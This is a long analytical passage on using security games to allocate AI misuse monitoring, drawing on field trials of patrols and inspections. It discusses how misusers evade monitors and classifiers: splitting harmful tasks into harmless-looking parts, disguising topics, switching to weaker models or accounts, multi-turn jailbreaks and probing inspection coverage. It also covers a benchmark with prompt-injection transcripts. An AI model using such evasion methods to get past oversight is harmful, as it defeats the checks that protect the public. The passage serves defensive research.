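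The obvious remedy is to visit some of those squares. Fang and colleagues let park managers reserve a share of patrols for unfamiliar ground, partly because poachers would otherwise notice the familiar routes and move. Patrollers in Malaysia found 1.09 signs of human activity per kilometre on 20 km of new ground, slightly more than on PAWS patrols overall. The sample is very small, but it gives no reason to think the unvisited areas were safe.

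The 2019 planner has a setting that instead reduces the score of squares where the prediction is uncertain, which are often squares that rangers have seldom patrolled. Xu and colleagues say this increases snare detection by 30% on average, but rangers did not test it in the field. The figure comes from a calculation that scored each plan with the reduced scores, so a plan designed to maximise those scores was bound to do at least as well as any other.

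A provider has the same difficulty if it trains a new classifier on exchanges its old one flagged, because it will have many examples of the misuse it already catches and few of the misuse it misses.

### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

The field tests avoided some of this bias by sending rangers to areas the researchers had chosen, without telling them which areas the model rated as dangerous.

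*Taking it for a Test Drive* reports the first large test, in Queen Elizabeth. Gholami, Ford and colleagues selected 27 areas, each made up of nine one-square-kilometre squares, and rangers walked 452 km in them over five months. The high-risk group was the five areas where the model had predicted poaching in at least five squares. The other 22 areas were low-risk.

Xu and colleagues then ran two trials in Murchison Falls and two in Srepok, adding medium-risk areas, which the table leaves out. In Murchison Falls they used places that rangers had rarely patrolled, and in Srepok they excluded the more heavily patrolled half of the park. "Finds" are snare sightings in Queen Elizabeth and squares with signs of poaching in the other two parks. The rates are calculated from the published counts and distances.

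| Test | High-risk: finds | High-risk: finds per 100 km | Low-risk: finds | Low-risk: finds per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, five months | 15 | 11.6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 | 8.4 | 2 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 | 8.6 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |

In Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers found about nine times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk areas. Gholami and colleagues report twelve times, but they divided rates they had already rounded. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any finds, and the reported standard deviation implies that 12 of the 15 finds came from a single area, so the model may only have been right about one area with many snares.

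In the first Murchison Falls trial, rangers found more per kilometre in the low-risk areas than in the high-risk ones. This seems to contradict the model, but it could easily be chance, because rangers made only two finds in the low-risk areas, in less than 13 km of walking. Xu and colleagues prefer to count finds per square, because their model predicts whether a square contains poaching. The high-risk areas had more finds per square in all four trials. But in the first trial rangers walked about 4 km in each high-risk square and only 1.3 km in each low-risk one, so they had a better chance of finding something in the high-risk squares.

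The best evidence comes from Srepok. In the first trial there, rangers covered similar distances per square in both risk groups (2.5 km and 2.3 km) and found poaching in 14 of the 42 high-risk squares and none of the 36 low-risk ones. The differences between risk groups were statistically significant in both Srepok trials. The model can evidently identify areas where poaching is likely in a park where it had very few recorded cases to learn from.

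### Snares found and poaching prevented

These tests checked the predictions. They did not test the planned routes or compare poaching in parks with and without PAWS.

Removing a snare probably does some good by itself, because it can no longer kill anything. But removing more snares does not show that there is less poaching. If poachers set 1,000 snares and rangers find 10% of them, the rangers remove 100 and leave 900. If better patrols raise the share to 20%, but poachers respond by setting 2,000 snares, the rangers remove 400 and leave 1,600.

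During the first month of the Srepok tests, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with two or three hundred in a typical month. The predictions may well have helped, but the park had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and nobody knows how many snares were in the forest. Xu and colleagues are wary of such comparisons, noting that an earlier trial in Queen Elizabeth compared one month's finds with historical averages and that factors other than the model might explain part of the increase.

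A more informative measure would be the number of finds on a few randomly chosen routes that rangers search equally carefully every season, preferably alongside counts of the animals. Accurate predictions can't substitute for this because they depend on poachers continuing to go to the kinds of places where they went before. If patrols began to drive poachers elsewhere, the model's accuracy would probably fall even though the patrols were starting to work.

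### Predictable and unpredictable inspections

Economists have tested enforcement more directly by randomly assigning different schedules to different places and measuring offences separately from arrests. Their trials did not use security-game software, but two compared predictable schedules with unpredictable ones.

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial run with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan during a campaign against drunk driving in 2010 and 2011. The trial covered 223 police stations, 76 of which served as controls. At each station, the police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Seventy-five stations held their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, on the same day each week where possible, and 72 moved them among the three places on random days. The researchers also varied the number of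 checkpoints, from one to three a week.

| Change in the station's area, during the campaign and 90 days after | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | about −8% (not significant) | −35% |
| Night deaths | about −22% (not significant) | −36% (weak evidence) |

The difference in accidents between the two schedules is statistically significant. The paper's abstract attributes reductions of 17% in accidents and 25% in deaths to rotating checkpoints, but its text gives these figures as averages for all the stations in the campaign. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from a research centre that supports randomized trials, attributes the reductions entirely to the stations with surprise checkpoints. That claim is too strong for deaths, because the difference between the schedules could easily be due to chance. All these results come from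 a campaign in which the police carried out only about 63% of the planned checkpoints.

At stations with fixed checkpoints, officers caught fewer drunk drivers per night when checks were more frequent, and that number fell as the weeks passed. Banerjee and colleagues think that many drivers were using other roads, since accidents in the area did not fall measurably. From arrests alone, police might have wrongly concluded that people were giving up drunk driving.

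*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) studied Chile's ban on selling hake in September, when this overfished species reproduces. Groups of fish sellers move together between street markets on fixed days of the week. In 2015 the researchers assigned 83 groups to inspections and left 23 without them. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule, such as the same day and time every week, and 44 on days that varied from week to week. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

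The researchers measured illegal sales by sending people who posed as customers and tried to buy hake. Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points relative to the control group. Predictable inspections reduced the share by 6 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two schedules is statistically significant (p = 0.036).

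Unpredictable inspections cost 10% more than predictable ones because inspectors had to be available for longer, but they cost $4.51 per fish saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable inspections. A campaign that told consumers about the ban cost $4.98 per fish saved, and the Chilean government chose to expand that instead. The trial lasted only a month, and its mystery shoppers could see whether a stall sold hake but not how much.

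Both trials support the game's basic advice to be unpredictable, since offenders avoid places that inspectors always visit, as in the two-domain example. The Chilean trial is the better test of predictability because the number of visits did not depend on whether they were predictable. In Rajasthan, the rotating checkpoints differed from the fixed ones in timing and location, so it is hard to separate the effect of surprise from that of covering more roads.

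### Offenders who learn to pass inspections

Chilean fish sellers also learned how to get through an inspection. Some kept their hake in a cooler behind the stall and sold it only to people who asked. Others put it on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors were more lenient about frozen fish. Many of them admitted to the mystery shoppers that it was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected groups were using one of these tricks.

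Where there were inspections but no information campaign, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points relative to the control group. When hidden and "frozen" fish are included, the reduction is 13 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

The basic security game leaves out this kind of learning because it assumes an inspection is as effective the tenth time as the first. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, each visit discourages sellers by making them expect more visits, but it also shows them what inspectors overlook. After enough visits, this learning can temporarily outweigh the deterrence, so that more inspections can lead to more illegal sales.

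The evidence for that last prediction is weak. Sales fell by 16 points in the groups with one visit a week and by 7 points in those with two, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). The paper still presents the harm from frequent inspections as a main finding. The evidence that sellers adopted the tricks is much stronger, and it should worry a provider, because a misuser may learn something about the classifier from every blocked request.

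### Concentrated and targeted inspections

Rotating inspections equally among all locations is not always best, even when offenders know the odds. Banerjee and colleagues used their results to estimate a model of how drivers learn about checkpoints, then simulated different ways of using 20 checkpoints over periods of up to 120 days.

| What drivers believe at the start | Best length of campaign | Share of checkpoints on the main road | Fall in drunk driving |
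|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs estimated from the trial | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| Correct beliefs about length and intensity | 20 days | 90% | 97% |

At the start of the trial, drivers expected a crackdown to last about three days and did not expect many checks on the third road. The police therefore had to spread their checkpoints to convince drivers that every road was risky. Drivers who already know the policy need no convincing, so the police can put most checkpoints on the main road, where the largest number of drivers will quickly see that the campaign has begun. The police still need some checkpoints on the other two roads, because drivers would otherwise know that those roads were safe.

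The second row is closer to the Stackelberg assumption that the attacker knows the defender's strategy. It supports unequal coverage, as does the security game, which is a reason not to read the trial as a case for equal rotation everywhere. In further simulations, announcing the start of the campaign made it more effective, which fits the idea that a defender can gain from a visible commitment.

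These simulations are much less certain than the trial. They rely on a very high estimate of how much drivers dislike meeting a checkpoint, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. In the second row, each minor road has a checkpoint on only about 5% of nights during the campaign, which is enough to keep nearly all drunk drivers away. A misuser who can open another account would have much less to fear from a 5% chance of inspection.

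The theoretical model in *Slippery Fish* also favours concentration when inspectors have too little capacity to deter sales in both of two markets. They should then target one and accept that sellers will use the other. If they have enough capacity, they do best in the long run by visiting both equally often. The two-domain example had a similar capacity threshold.

Random inspections were least successful in Gujarat, another Indian state. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The factories complied with pollution standards only slightly more often. They were more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, according to an earlier version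 of the paper.

When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to pollute most. In simulations using estimates from the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

This result counts against spreading inspections evenly at random, which a security game would not recommend either. The Gujarat trial poses more of a challenge to the usual emphasis in security games on predicting where an attacker will strike next. The regulator gained most from knowing which factories were likely to be the worst offenders, even though Duflo and colleagues describe its information about their pollution as poor.

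## What counts as a target when the attack is a query

Factories, market stalls and squares of forest stay where they are, so an inspector can list them all before deciding where to go. The standard security game requires such a list, and it assumes the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chose and whether the defender was covering it. An AI provider has to build its list from a stream of queries, and none of the obvious ways of doing so fully meets these conditions.

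### The proposal to use security games for AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, make a general case for applying security games to AI. One of them, Milind Tambe, also worked on the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard systems. They propose three uses:

1. **Auditing training feedback.** Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and a dishonest annotator can submit misleading ones. Corrupting 1–5% of these judgements can noticeably change a model's outputs. The developer commits to a plan for rechecking a limited number of judgements, and the attacker chooses which to corrupt.
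2. **Allocating evaluators.** A company testing a model has to divide its reviewers among domains such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding but more harmful in medicine.
3. **Assigning models to tasks.** A company with several models decides which one handles each task, knowing that attackers may look for tasks it has given to weaker models.

Proponents of using security games to allocate AI monitoring argue mainly that oversight is scarce and attackers adapt to it. A fixed filter may encourage people to write things that just pass it, while random audits are harder to plan around. Proponents accept that an attacker will rarely know the whole auditing plan, but argue that a plan that works against a partly informed attacker should also work in milder conditions. They also cite the record of security games already used to schedule patrols, though the evidence that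 those patrols deterred attackers is thin.

In the third proposal, the "attacker" can also be nature, meaning the worst failures that might happen by accident. But accidents, unlike misusers, do not move to wherever inspection is thin. Suppose the harm in the two-domain example came from accidental errors, equally common in A and B, with the same payoffs as before. Inspecting all of A would leave an average loss of 1, compared with 1.75 for the split that was best against a misuser. Planning for the worst case is a reasonable precaution, but it can increase the average loss when no one is exploiting gaps in inspection.

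Kim and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Estimating payoffs for the feedback game would require knowing how much each corrupted judgement changes the model. In evaluation, rare and severe failures should count for more than the average error rate. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no common framework for treating them as the defender's resources. The range of possible tasks is open-ended, and their payoffs can change quickly. Many tasks have several steps, and it is unclear how to represent a weakness in a chain of steps as a target.

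Kim and colleagues published the paper in a conference track for "Blue Sky Ideas", and it reports no experiments. They do not model the review of users' queries. They come closest in their second proposal, where they suggest that the same method could guide monitoring after release, with domains as the targets.

### Five possible targets

| Target | What coverage would mean | What else the payoffs depend on |
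|---|---|---|
| Topic domain | Share of requests on that topic that get close inspection | Which request the misuser makes, and how it looks |
| Account | Probability that the provider reviews the account in a given period | What the misuser asks for, and which other accounts they have |
| Exchange | Probability that this exchange gets close inspection | Earlier exchanges, and what the misuser already has |
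| Conversation | Probability that a monitor or reviewer reads it | When the inspection happens, and what other conversations supplied |
| Model version | How strongly the provider protects that model | What help other models offer |

**Topic domains** are most like flights or airport terminals, because the list is short and some items clearly matter more than others. OpenAI already directs inspection partly by topic. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out content about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and a second model that examines that content and blocks high-risk answers.

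Inspection does not always stop misuse. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. A provider could include these catch rates in the game, as PROTECT did for boat patrols, but they are averages over the test set, and a misuser will look for the requests that get through. A misuser can also make a request look as if it belongs to another topic, a problem air marshals do not have with flights.

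**Accounts** are useful because they give a provider some information about who is asking. Once an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may give it deeper automated review and sometimes human review. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Similarly, the Gujarat regulator concentrated on the factories it expected to pollute most.

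In the game, however, an account is closer to an attacker than to a target. A misuser values an account only for what it lets them request, and they can lengthen a list of accounts by opening another. Information about accounts may fit better in a list of attacker types, like the one ARMOR used. Business customers may also serve thousands of users through one account, so OpenAI lets them attach an identifier for each user. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool".

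A classifier scores **single exchanges**, but nobody can list them in advance because the misuser writes them. The provider has to set a rule, such as inspecting everything above a certain score, and the target becomes a class of exchanges that the rule treats alike. Payoffs are a bigger problem, because the same answer can be harmless in one conversation and the last piece a misuser needs in another. Earlier classifiers that examined outputs in isolation had weaknesses, so Cunningham and colleagues built classifiers that judge each answer in the context of the full conversation.

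**Whole conversations** supply that context, but a misuser can freely start a new one. The timing of a monitor's alarm within the conversation also matters.

**Model versions** form another short list, and the stronger models are generally worth more to a misuser. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. In the GPT-5.6 family, classifiers that read the model's internal activity protect the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, but not the cheapest one, Luna. Users can easily retry blocked prompts on a less capable model, which is a reasonable design if that model cannot do much harm. The payoff from attacking one version therefore depends on which prompts the others will answer. Protecting one model also takes nothing from the others except computing and staff time, whereas moving a patrol boat leaves another place unguarded. A list of models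 is therefore little help in deciding where to send reviewers.

Domains are probably the best unit for dividing a review budget, as long as the provider remembers that each domain's payoffs are averages over very different requests. To detect misuse, the provider also needs to look at accounts and conversations.

### A conversation as a series of moves

Han and Zhu (2025), in *A Dynamic Stackelberg Game Framework for Agentic AI Defense Against LLM Jailbreaking*, model the conversation itself instead of using a list of targets. A jailbreak is a prompt, or series of prompts, that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The misuser sends a prompt, the model accepts, rejects or redirects it, and the misuser sees the response before writing the next prompt. After a fixed number of rounds, the misuser scores 1 and the defender −1 for a jailbreak, the scores are reversed for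 a block, and both score zero for a safe interaction.

The defender solves the game backwards, starting with the last round. For every possible history before that round, the defender works out the misuser's best reply to each response it could give, and chooses the response that leads to the best outcome for itself. It then does the same for each earlier round, back to the first.

Real conversations branch far too much for this. Han and Zhu instead propose a defender called the Purple Agent, which samples possible continuations using a method from path planning and intervenes if one of them leads to a jailbreak. They illustrate the idea with a case study but report no measured results. A later version of the paper, *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, adds a condition under which the misuser can no longer gain by changing the prompts.

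This model captures how a prompt's value depends on what came before it, which the standard security game leaves out. But its defender reads every message, so although it is a Stackelberg game, it lacks a security game's problem of allocating scarce inspections. A provider therefore can't use it to decide how to allocate a review budget. The model also counts all jailbreaks the same, however harmful the answer, and includes no honest users who could be blocked by mistake.

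### Tasks split into harmless-looking parts

The basic game assumes that the attacker hits one target. Korzhyk and colleagues also analyse attackers who hit several at once, adding up the payoffs from each target. That works if the payoff from one attack doesn't depend on the others. But a misuser who splits a task into several queries needs the parts to fit together, and each part may be worth nothing alone.

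Suppose a harmful task has four parts and is worth 8 to the misuser when complete. The provider inspects each part independently with probability one half and always stops the parts it inspects. If each part were worth 2 by itself, the misuser would expect 4. A misuser who needs all four parts succeeds only one time in 16 and expects 0.5, ignoring penalties and repeated attempts. On this calculation, decomposition helps the provider because it has to stop only one part. OpenAI argues similarly in the GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain.

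The argument depends on the provider recognising a harmful part when it inspects one. Misusers split up tasks to prevent this. If a reviewer reads a harmless-looking request and lets it through, the misuser gets the same payoff with or without inspection, so more coverage of single exchanges achieves nothing. In most real cases, the provider can probably recognise some parts of a harmful task but not others, because some are hard to disguise.

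Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, try to solve this by tracking what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components that each harmful task requires. The Magnet detector checks which components each conversation has produced and adds them to a permanent record for that user ID. It flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of the components for any one task. Ordinary conversations in between don't lower that share, though they would lower an average score.

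The method can only recognise tasks that the experts have listed, and Isak and Dressman assume that the misuser keeps to one account. Decomposition makes the problem very different from the standard game because the payoffs depend on the user's whole history. The same exchange may be worth nothing to one user and complete the task for another.

### Detecting harm in time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well 17 monitor configurations recognise decomposed tasks within a single conversation. The benchmark, published in October 2026, has about 6,200 transcripts in which an AI agent carries out requests with tools such as email and web search. Some transcripts are harmless and are included for comparison. Others contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that reach the agent through something it reads, so the user is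 not the misuser.

Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action until it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those messages counts as timely, while a flag at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

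These are the results for decomposed tasks with four of the monitors, all running on the same model, Gemma 4:

| What the monitor does | Ranking score | Flagged at any point | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the conversation so far and judges the intent of the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the conversation so far and judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
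| Picks out passages from the conversation, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The ranking score is the probability that the monitor rates a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one. The two percentages are measured at a false-positive rate of up to 10%, with the threshold chosen separately for each. The last column is somewhat too high because Pramod and colleagues picked those thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Fixing the thresholds beforehand lowered the timing results by about 12 percentage points on average.

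The monitor with the highest ranking score had the worst timing in the table. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often when the agent was only preparing for the harmful step. For a provider, an early flag is much less serious than a late one, because an early block still prevents the harm. In a sample of 21 early flags, only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. The timing results therefore probably understate how well the monitors would work in practice, at least for a provider that only wants to stop misuse.

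When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the transcripts on most models. Reviewers would then spend time on attempts that had already failed, though reviewing them might help identify a misuser.

The high ranking scores do not prove that decomposition is easy to detect. The monitor that saw only one message at a time scored 0.90, so many of the steps in these transcripts must have looked suspicious on their own. The benchmark does not test tasks spread across several conversations or accounts. A single AI model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools. Pramod and colleagues say that good results show nothing about robustness to someone deliberately evading the monitor. A false-positive rate of 10% is about 200 times the share of live traffic that Anthropic's latest classifier flagged. The false-positive rate on ordinary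 traffic would presumably be lower, because the benchmark's harmless transcripts resemble the harmful ones.

### Putting numbers on harm

Besides a satisfactory list of targets, the provider needs a value for each one. Misusers may seek help with anything from a scam email that costs someone a few hundred dollars to an attack that could kill thousands of people. Estimates at the severe end can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because there are few past cases to learn from. The evaluators who valued ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for their estimates.

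Errors of that size greatly change the answer. In the two-domain example, this happens when the provider misjudges the value of an uninspected success in domain A.

| Provider's estimate for A | True value for A | Coverage of A | Provider's loss | Loss with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 0.625 | 28.75 | 3.59 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.93 | 3.59 | 1.75 |

A provider loses eight times as much as it needs to if it underestimates A by a factor of ten, but only about twice as much if it overestimates A by the same factor. This is a reason to lean towards high estimates for the most dangerous domains. Raising the estimates for every domain would undo the benefit, since the split depends on how the domains compare.

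Misusers and providers may value the same request differently. A scammer chooses requests that make money, which may not be the ones that do the most damage. A provider that uses its own harm estimates to predict what misusers want will overprotect some domains that few misusers care about. It could estimate the two sets of payoffs separately, perhaps from attributes of the requests, as IRIS did for flights. But it would have plenty of data on common fraud and very little on the rarest and worst kinds of misuse.

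### Misusers who go elsewhere

A blocked misuser may turn to another provider or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider watching. Suppose an open-weight model offers help worth 2.5 in the two-domain example, where the misuser got 3 under an even split of inspection and 1.75 under the best split. When the provider moves from the even split to the best one, the misuser switches to the open-weight model. The provider's recorded losses fall from 3 to zero, but total harm falls only to 2.5, and more inspection would not reduce it further.

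A provider that wants to reduce harm overall should try to minimise the additional harm its model makes possible, whereas for airport police it may be enough to drive an attacker elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) takes the provider's approach. It assumes the misuser also has a weaker model without safeguards. Its test questions are difficult for weak models, and strong, safety-trained models consistently refuse them. The benchmark measures "misuse uplift", or how much the misuser gains from access to the stronger model.

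Counting uplift can reverse a provider's priorities. Suppose a misuser can do 8 units of harm with the provider's model in domain A and 4 in domain B, but could do 7 in A and none in B with an open-weight model. Stopping a misuser in A then prevents only 1 unit of harm, because the misuser can switch to the open-weight model, while stopping one in B prevents 4. A provider that counted only misuse on its own service would treat A as twice as important as B.

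When there are several providers, each one's protection affects the others. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) analyses defenders who each protect their own targets. In the simplest version, the attacker strikes the least protected target. Suppose there are ten defenders with one target each, full protection costs 20 per target, and a successful attack costs its victim 100. Each defender wants to avoid being the least protected, so all ten buy full protection and together spend 200 to prevent a loss of 100. Lou and colleagues add that the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is not well defined in such a game, since the attacker cannot break a tie in every defender's favour.

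AI misuse differs from this model because most of the harm falls on outsiders. A provider might protect too much in order to keep misusers off its own service, or too little because other people bear the damage. *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) gives a similar group of defenders a coordinator, who reimburses them from a limited budget and tries to minimise the total loss across all targets. The nearest equivalent for AI providers would be a regulator or an agreement between companies.

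Counting uplift can lead providers to inspect too little unless they coordinate. If two companies offer equally capable models, each can argue that its own inspection prevents nothing because a misuser would get the same help from the other. If both act on that argument, neither inspects, even though together they could prevent a lot of harm. A provider can reasonably subtract the help an open-weight model already offers, since nobody can recall every downloaded copy. It should be much more reluctant to subtract what a competitor offers, because the competitor can still improve its safeguards.

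## What the attacker can observe

A misuser has to find out how well each domain or provider is defended before choosing between them. In the standard security game, the attacker already knows the coverage of every target.

### Four kinds of knowledge

An attacker might know any of four things about a defence.

| What the attacker knows | At an airport | At an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| That a policy exists | Police set up random checkpoints | The provider screens requests about biology |
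| The coverage probabilities | The north road has a checkpoint on 30% of mornings | 30% of biology requests get close inspection |
| The actual draw | The north road has no checkpoint this morning | This request will not get close inspection |
| The outcome of their own attempts | Police caught them, or didn't | The model answered some requests and refused others |

In the standard game, the attacker knows the probability that each target is monitored but not which targets have been selected for monitoring. The attacker strikes only once, so has no earlier attempts to learn from.

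The provider needs to hide which domain it draws for inspection. In the two-domain example, a misuser who knows only that the provider inspects A with probability 0.625 and B with probability 0.375 can expect to gain 1.75. If the provider inspects one whole domain each day and the misuser can see which, the misuser always chooses the other, gaining 4 when the provider inspects A and 8 when it inspects B, or 5.5 on average. The provider would then do better to inspect A every day, which would limit its loss to 4.

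Real attackers can sometimes see where a patrol is. *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012) studies a version of the game in which the attacker observes the defender's current location and uses it to infer where the defender might go next.

### The argument for assuming full observation

The usual argument for assuming that the attacker knows the coverage has four premises:

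1. Serious attackers study the defences before they strike.
2. The defender keeps the same mixed strategy for long enough that they can learn it.
3. They cannot see the day's draw in time to use it.
4. If they actually know less than this, a defender who planned for a fully informed attacker loses little.

*Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues) cites past attacks and security experts' advice as evidence that attackers carry out surveillance. In its airport example, the attackers watch the checkpoints for 20 days and strike a week later. Such an attack is too complicated to launch the moment someone notices an unguarded road, so the model assumes that attackers don't know which checkpoints were randomly chosen for that day. But surveillance costs money, delays the attack and may get the attackers caught, so they will usually act on partial knowledge of the defender's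 strategy.

Assuming a stable strategy is reasonable at an airport, where the police don't know when someone is watching. AI providers change their safeguards more often, as OpenAI does with its cyber safeguards at each launch, so a misuser's knowledge can go out of date. The premise about the draw is the least convincing for AI, because a misuser who finds a gap doesn't need a week to prepare before using it, since the request that finds the gap also gets the answer.

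Few people would claim attackers know the coverage exactly, so the argument depends heavily on its last premise. Several papers have examined how much the defender loses when that premise is applied.

### When the attacker sees nothing

Korzhyk and colleagues compared full observation with none. Their main result is that the Stackelberg coverage is also a Nash strategy if every resource can cover any subset of the targets it is assigned. When the attacker cannot see the coverage, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best expected payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left that payoff higher than necessary. The defender could then increase coverage of all the attacker's favourite targets at once without making any other target more attractive. This would improve the defender's own payoff, so the original strategy could not have been optimal.

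The result can fail if a resource must cover several targets together. In one example, a single guard protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if it is guarded and 9 if not, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if it is guarded and −3 if not. If the guard spends half the time on the first pair, the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2 and, under the usual tie-breaking rule, attacks target 1. The defender then expects 9.5. If the guard spent more time on the first pair, the attacker would switch to target 2. But if the attacker can't see the coverage, the defender has no reason to guard the second pair, so the guard always protects the first. The attacker expects this and attacks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

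Air marshals have this problem because they must fly complete tours, but it may be rare in practice. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings, all with ten targets. When the attacker could hit only one target, fewer than 6% of games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not also a Nash strategy, and this share fell to zero as the defender had more schedules to choose from.

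Failures were much more common when the attacker could hit two or three targets, which is closer to a misuser's situation. In the following example, the defender has one guard and the attacker hits two of the three targets.

| Target | Attacker: covered / uncovered | Defender: covered / uncovered | Coverage if the attacker sees it | Coverage if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 3 | −10 / −11 | 2/3 | 0 |
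| 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / −3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / −3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Guarding target 1 hardly reduces the damage from an attack on it, but it can deter the attacker from choosing that target. An attacker who sees the coverage hits targets 2 and 3, and the defender's expected payoff is −5. If the attacker can't see the coverage, guarding target 1 deters nobody, so the defender leaves it unguarded. The attacker then hits target 1 and one of the others, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −12.5. A provider that guards its most dangerous domain mainly to deter misusers therefore needs them to know that it is guarded.

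Korzhyk and colleagues suggest a model for future research in which the attacker sees the coverage with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. Most real attackers are between these two cases and make a limited number of observations.

### A few observations

An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, sees a fixed number of draws and updates the belief by Bayes' rule. If the attacker starts with no particular expectation, the estimated probability of an allocation is

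(times seen + 1) / (number of observations + number of possible allocations).

With two possible allocations, an attacker who sees the first one on three days out of four estimates its probability as 4/6, or about 0.67.

Letting the attacker observe more can help the defender. Suppose one guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker. After one observation, the attacker always strikes the target that looked unguarded, so the defender must split coverage almost evenly and loses about 0.50. After two observations, the attacker has often seen each target guarded once. The attacker then believes the coverage is equal and picks the slightly more valuable target. The defender can reduce the loss to 0.47 by guarding that target about 61% of the time.

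In random games with payoffs between −100 and 100, An and colleagues measured how much the defender loses by misjudging the number of observations.

| Observations the attacker makes | Loss from planning for full knowledge | Loss from planning for 5 observations | Loss from planning for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 26.2 | 21.7 | 0 |

These losses depend on an attacker who learns very slowly, so they are weaker evidence against assuming full observation than they appear. The games had five targets and one guard, and by default the attacker began with a strong belief that all five were equally likely to be guarded. Even after seeing the guard at the same target ten times in a row, this attacker would raise the estimated chance that the target was guarded only from 20% to 32%. Misusers probably learn faster. The defender also knew the attacker's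 initial belief, but a provider is unlikely to know what misusers believe.

An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, let the attacker decide when to stop watching. Each observation costs λ. Let *M* be the largest difference between the attacker's uncovered and covered payoffs for any target. The attacker makes at most roughly *M*/λ observations, because each new one changes the attacker's beliefs less than the one before but costs the same. As λ approaches zero, the defender's best strategy approaches the ordinary Stackelberg strategy.

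In the two-domain example, *M* is 10. If each observation reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.5, the attacker makes at most about 20 observations. If the reduction is 0.001, the limit is about 10,000. The assumption of full observation may therefore suit a misuser who loses little from each test query better than it suits the terrorists researchers originally made it for.

### Guessing that everything is equally likely

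People with little information tend to assume that all possibilities are equally likely, and they are slow to abandon this assumption. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, represent this anchoring with

perceived probability = α / (number of allocations) + (1 − α) × (true probability),

where α falls from 1 to 0 as people learn more.

A provider could try to exploit anchoring. With α at 0.5 in the two-domain example, a misuser perceives a true coverage of 0.75 for A as 0.625, which makes the two domains look equally good. With coverage just below 0.75, the misuser goes to A and has an expected payoff of only about 0.5 instead of 1.75. But a misuser who has worked out the true coverage will go to B and get 2.5. This therefore works only on badly informed misusers, and it leaves the provider worse off if they learn the true coverage.

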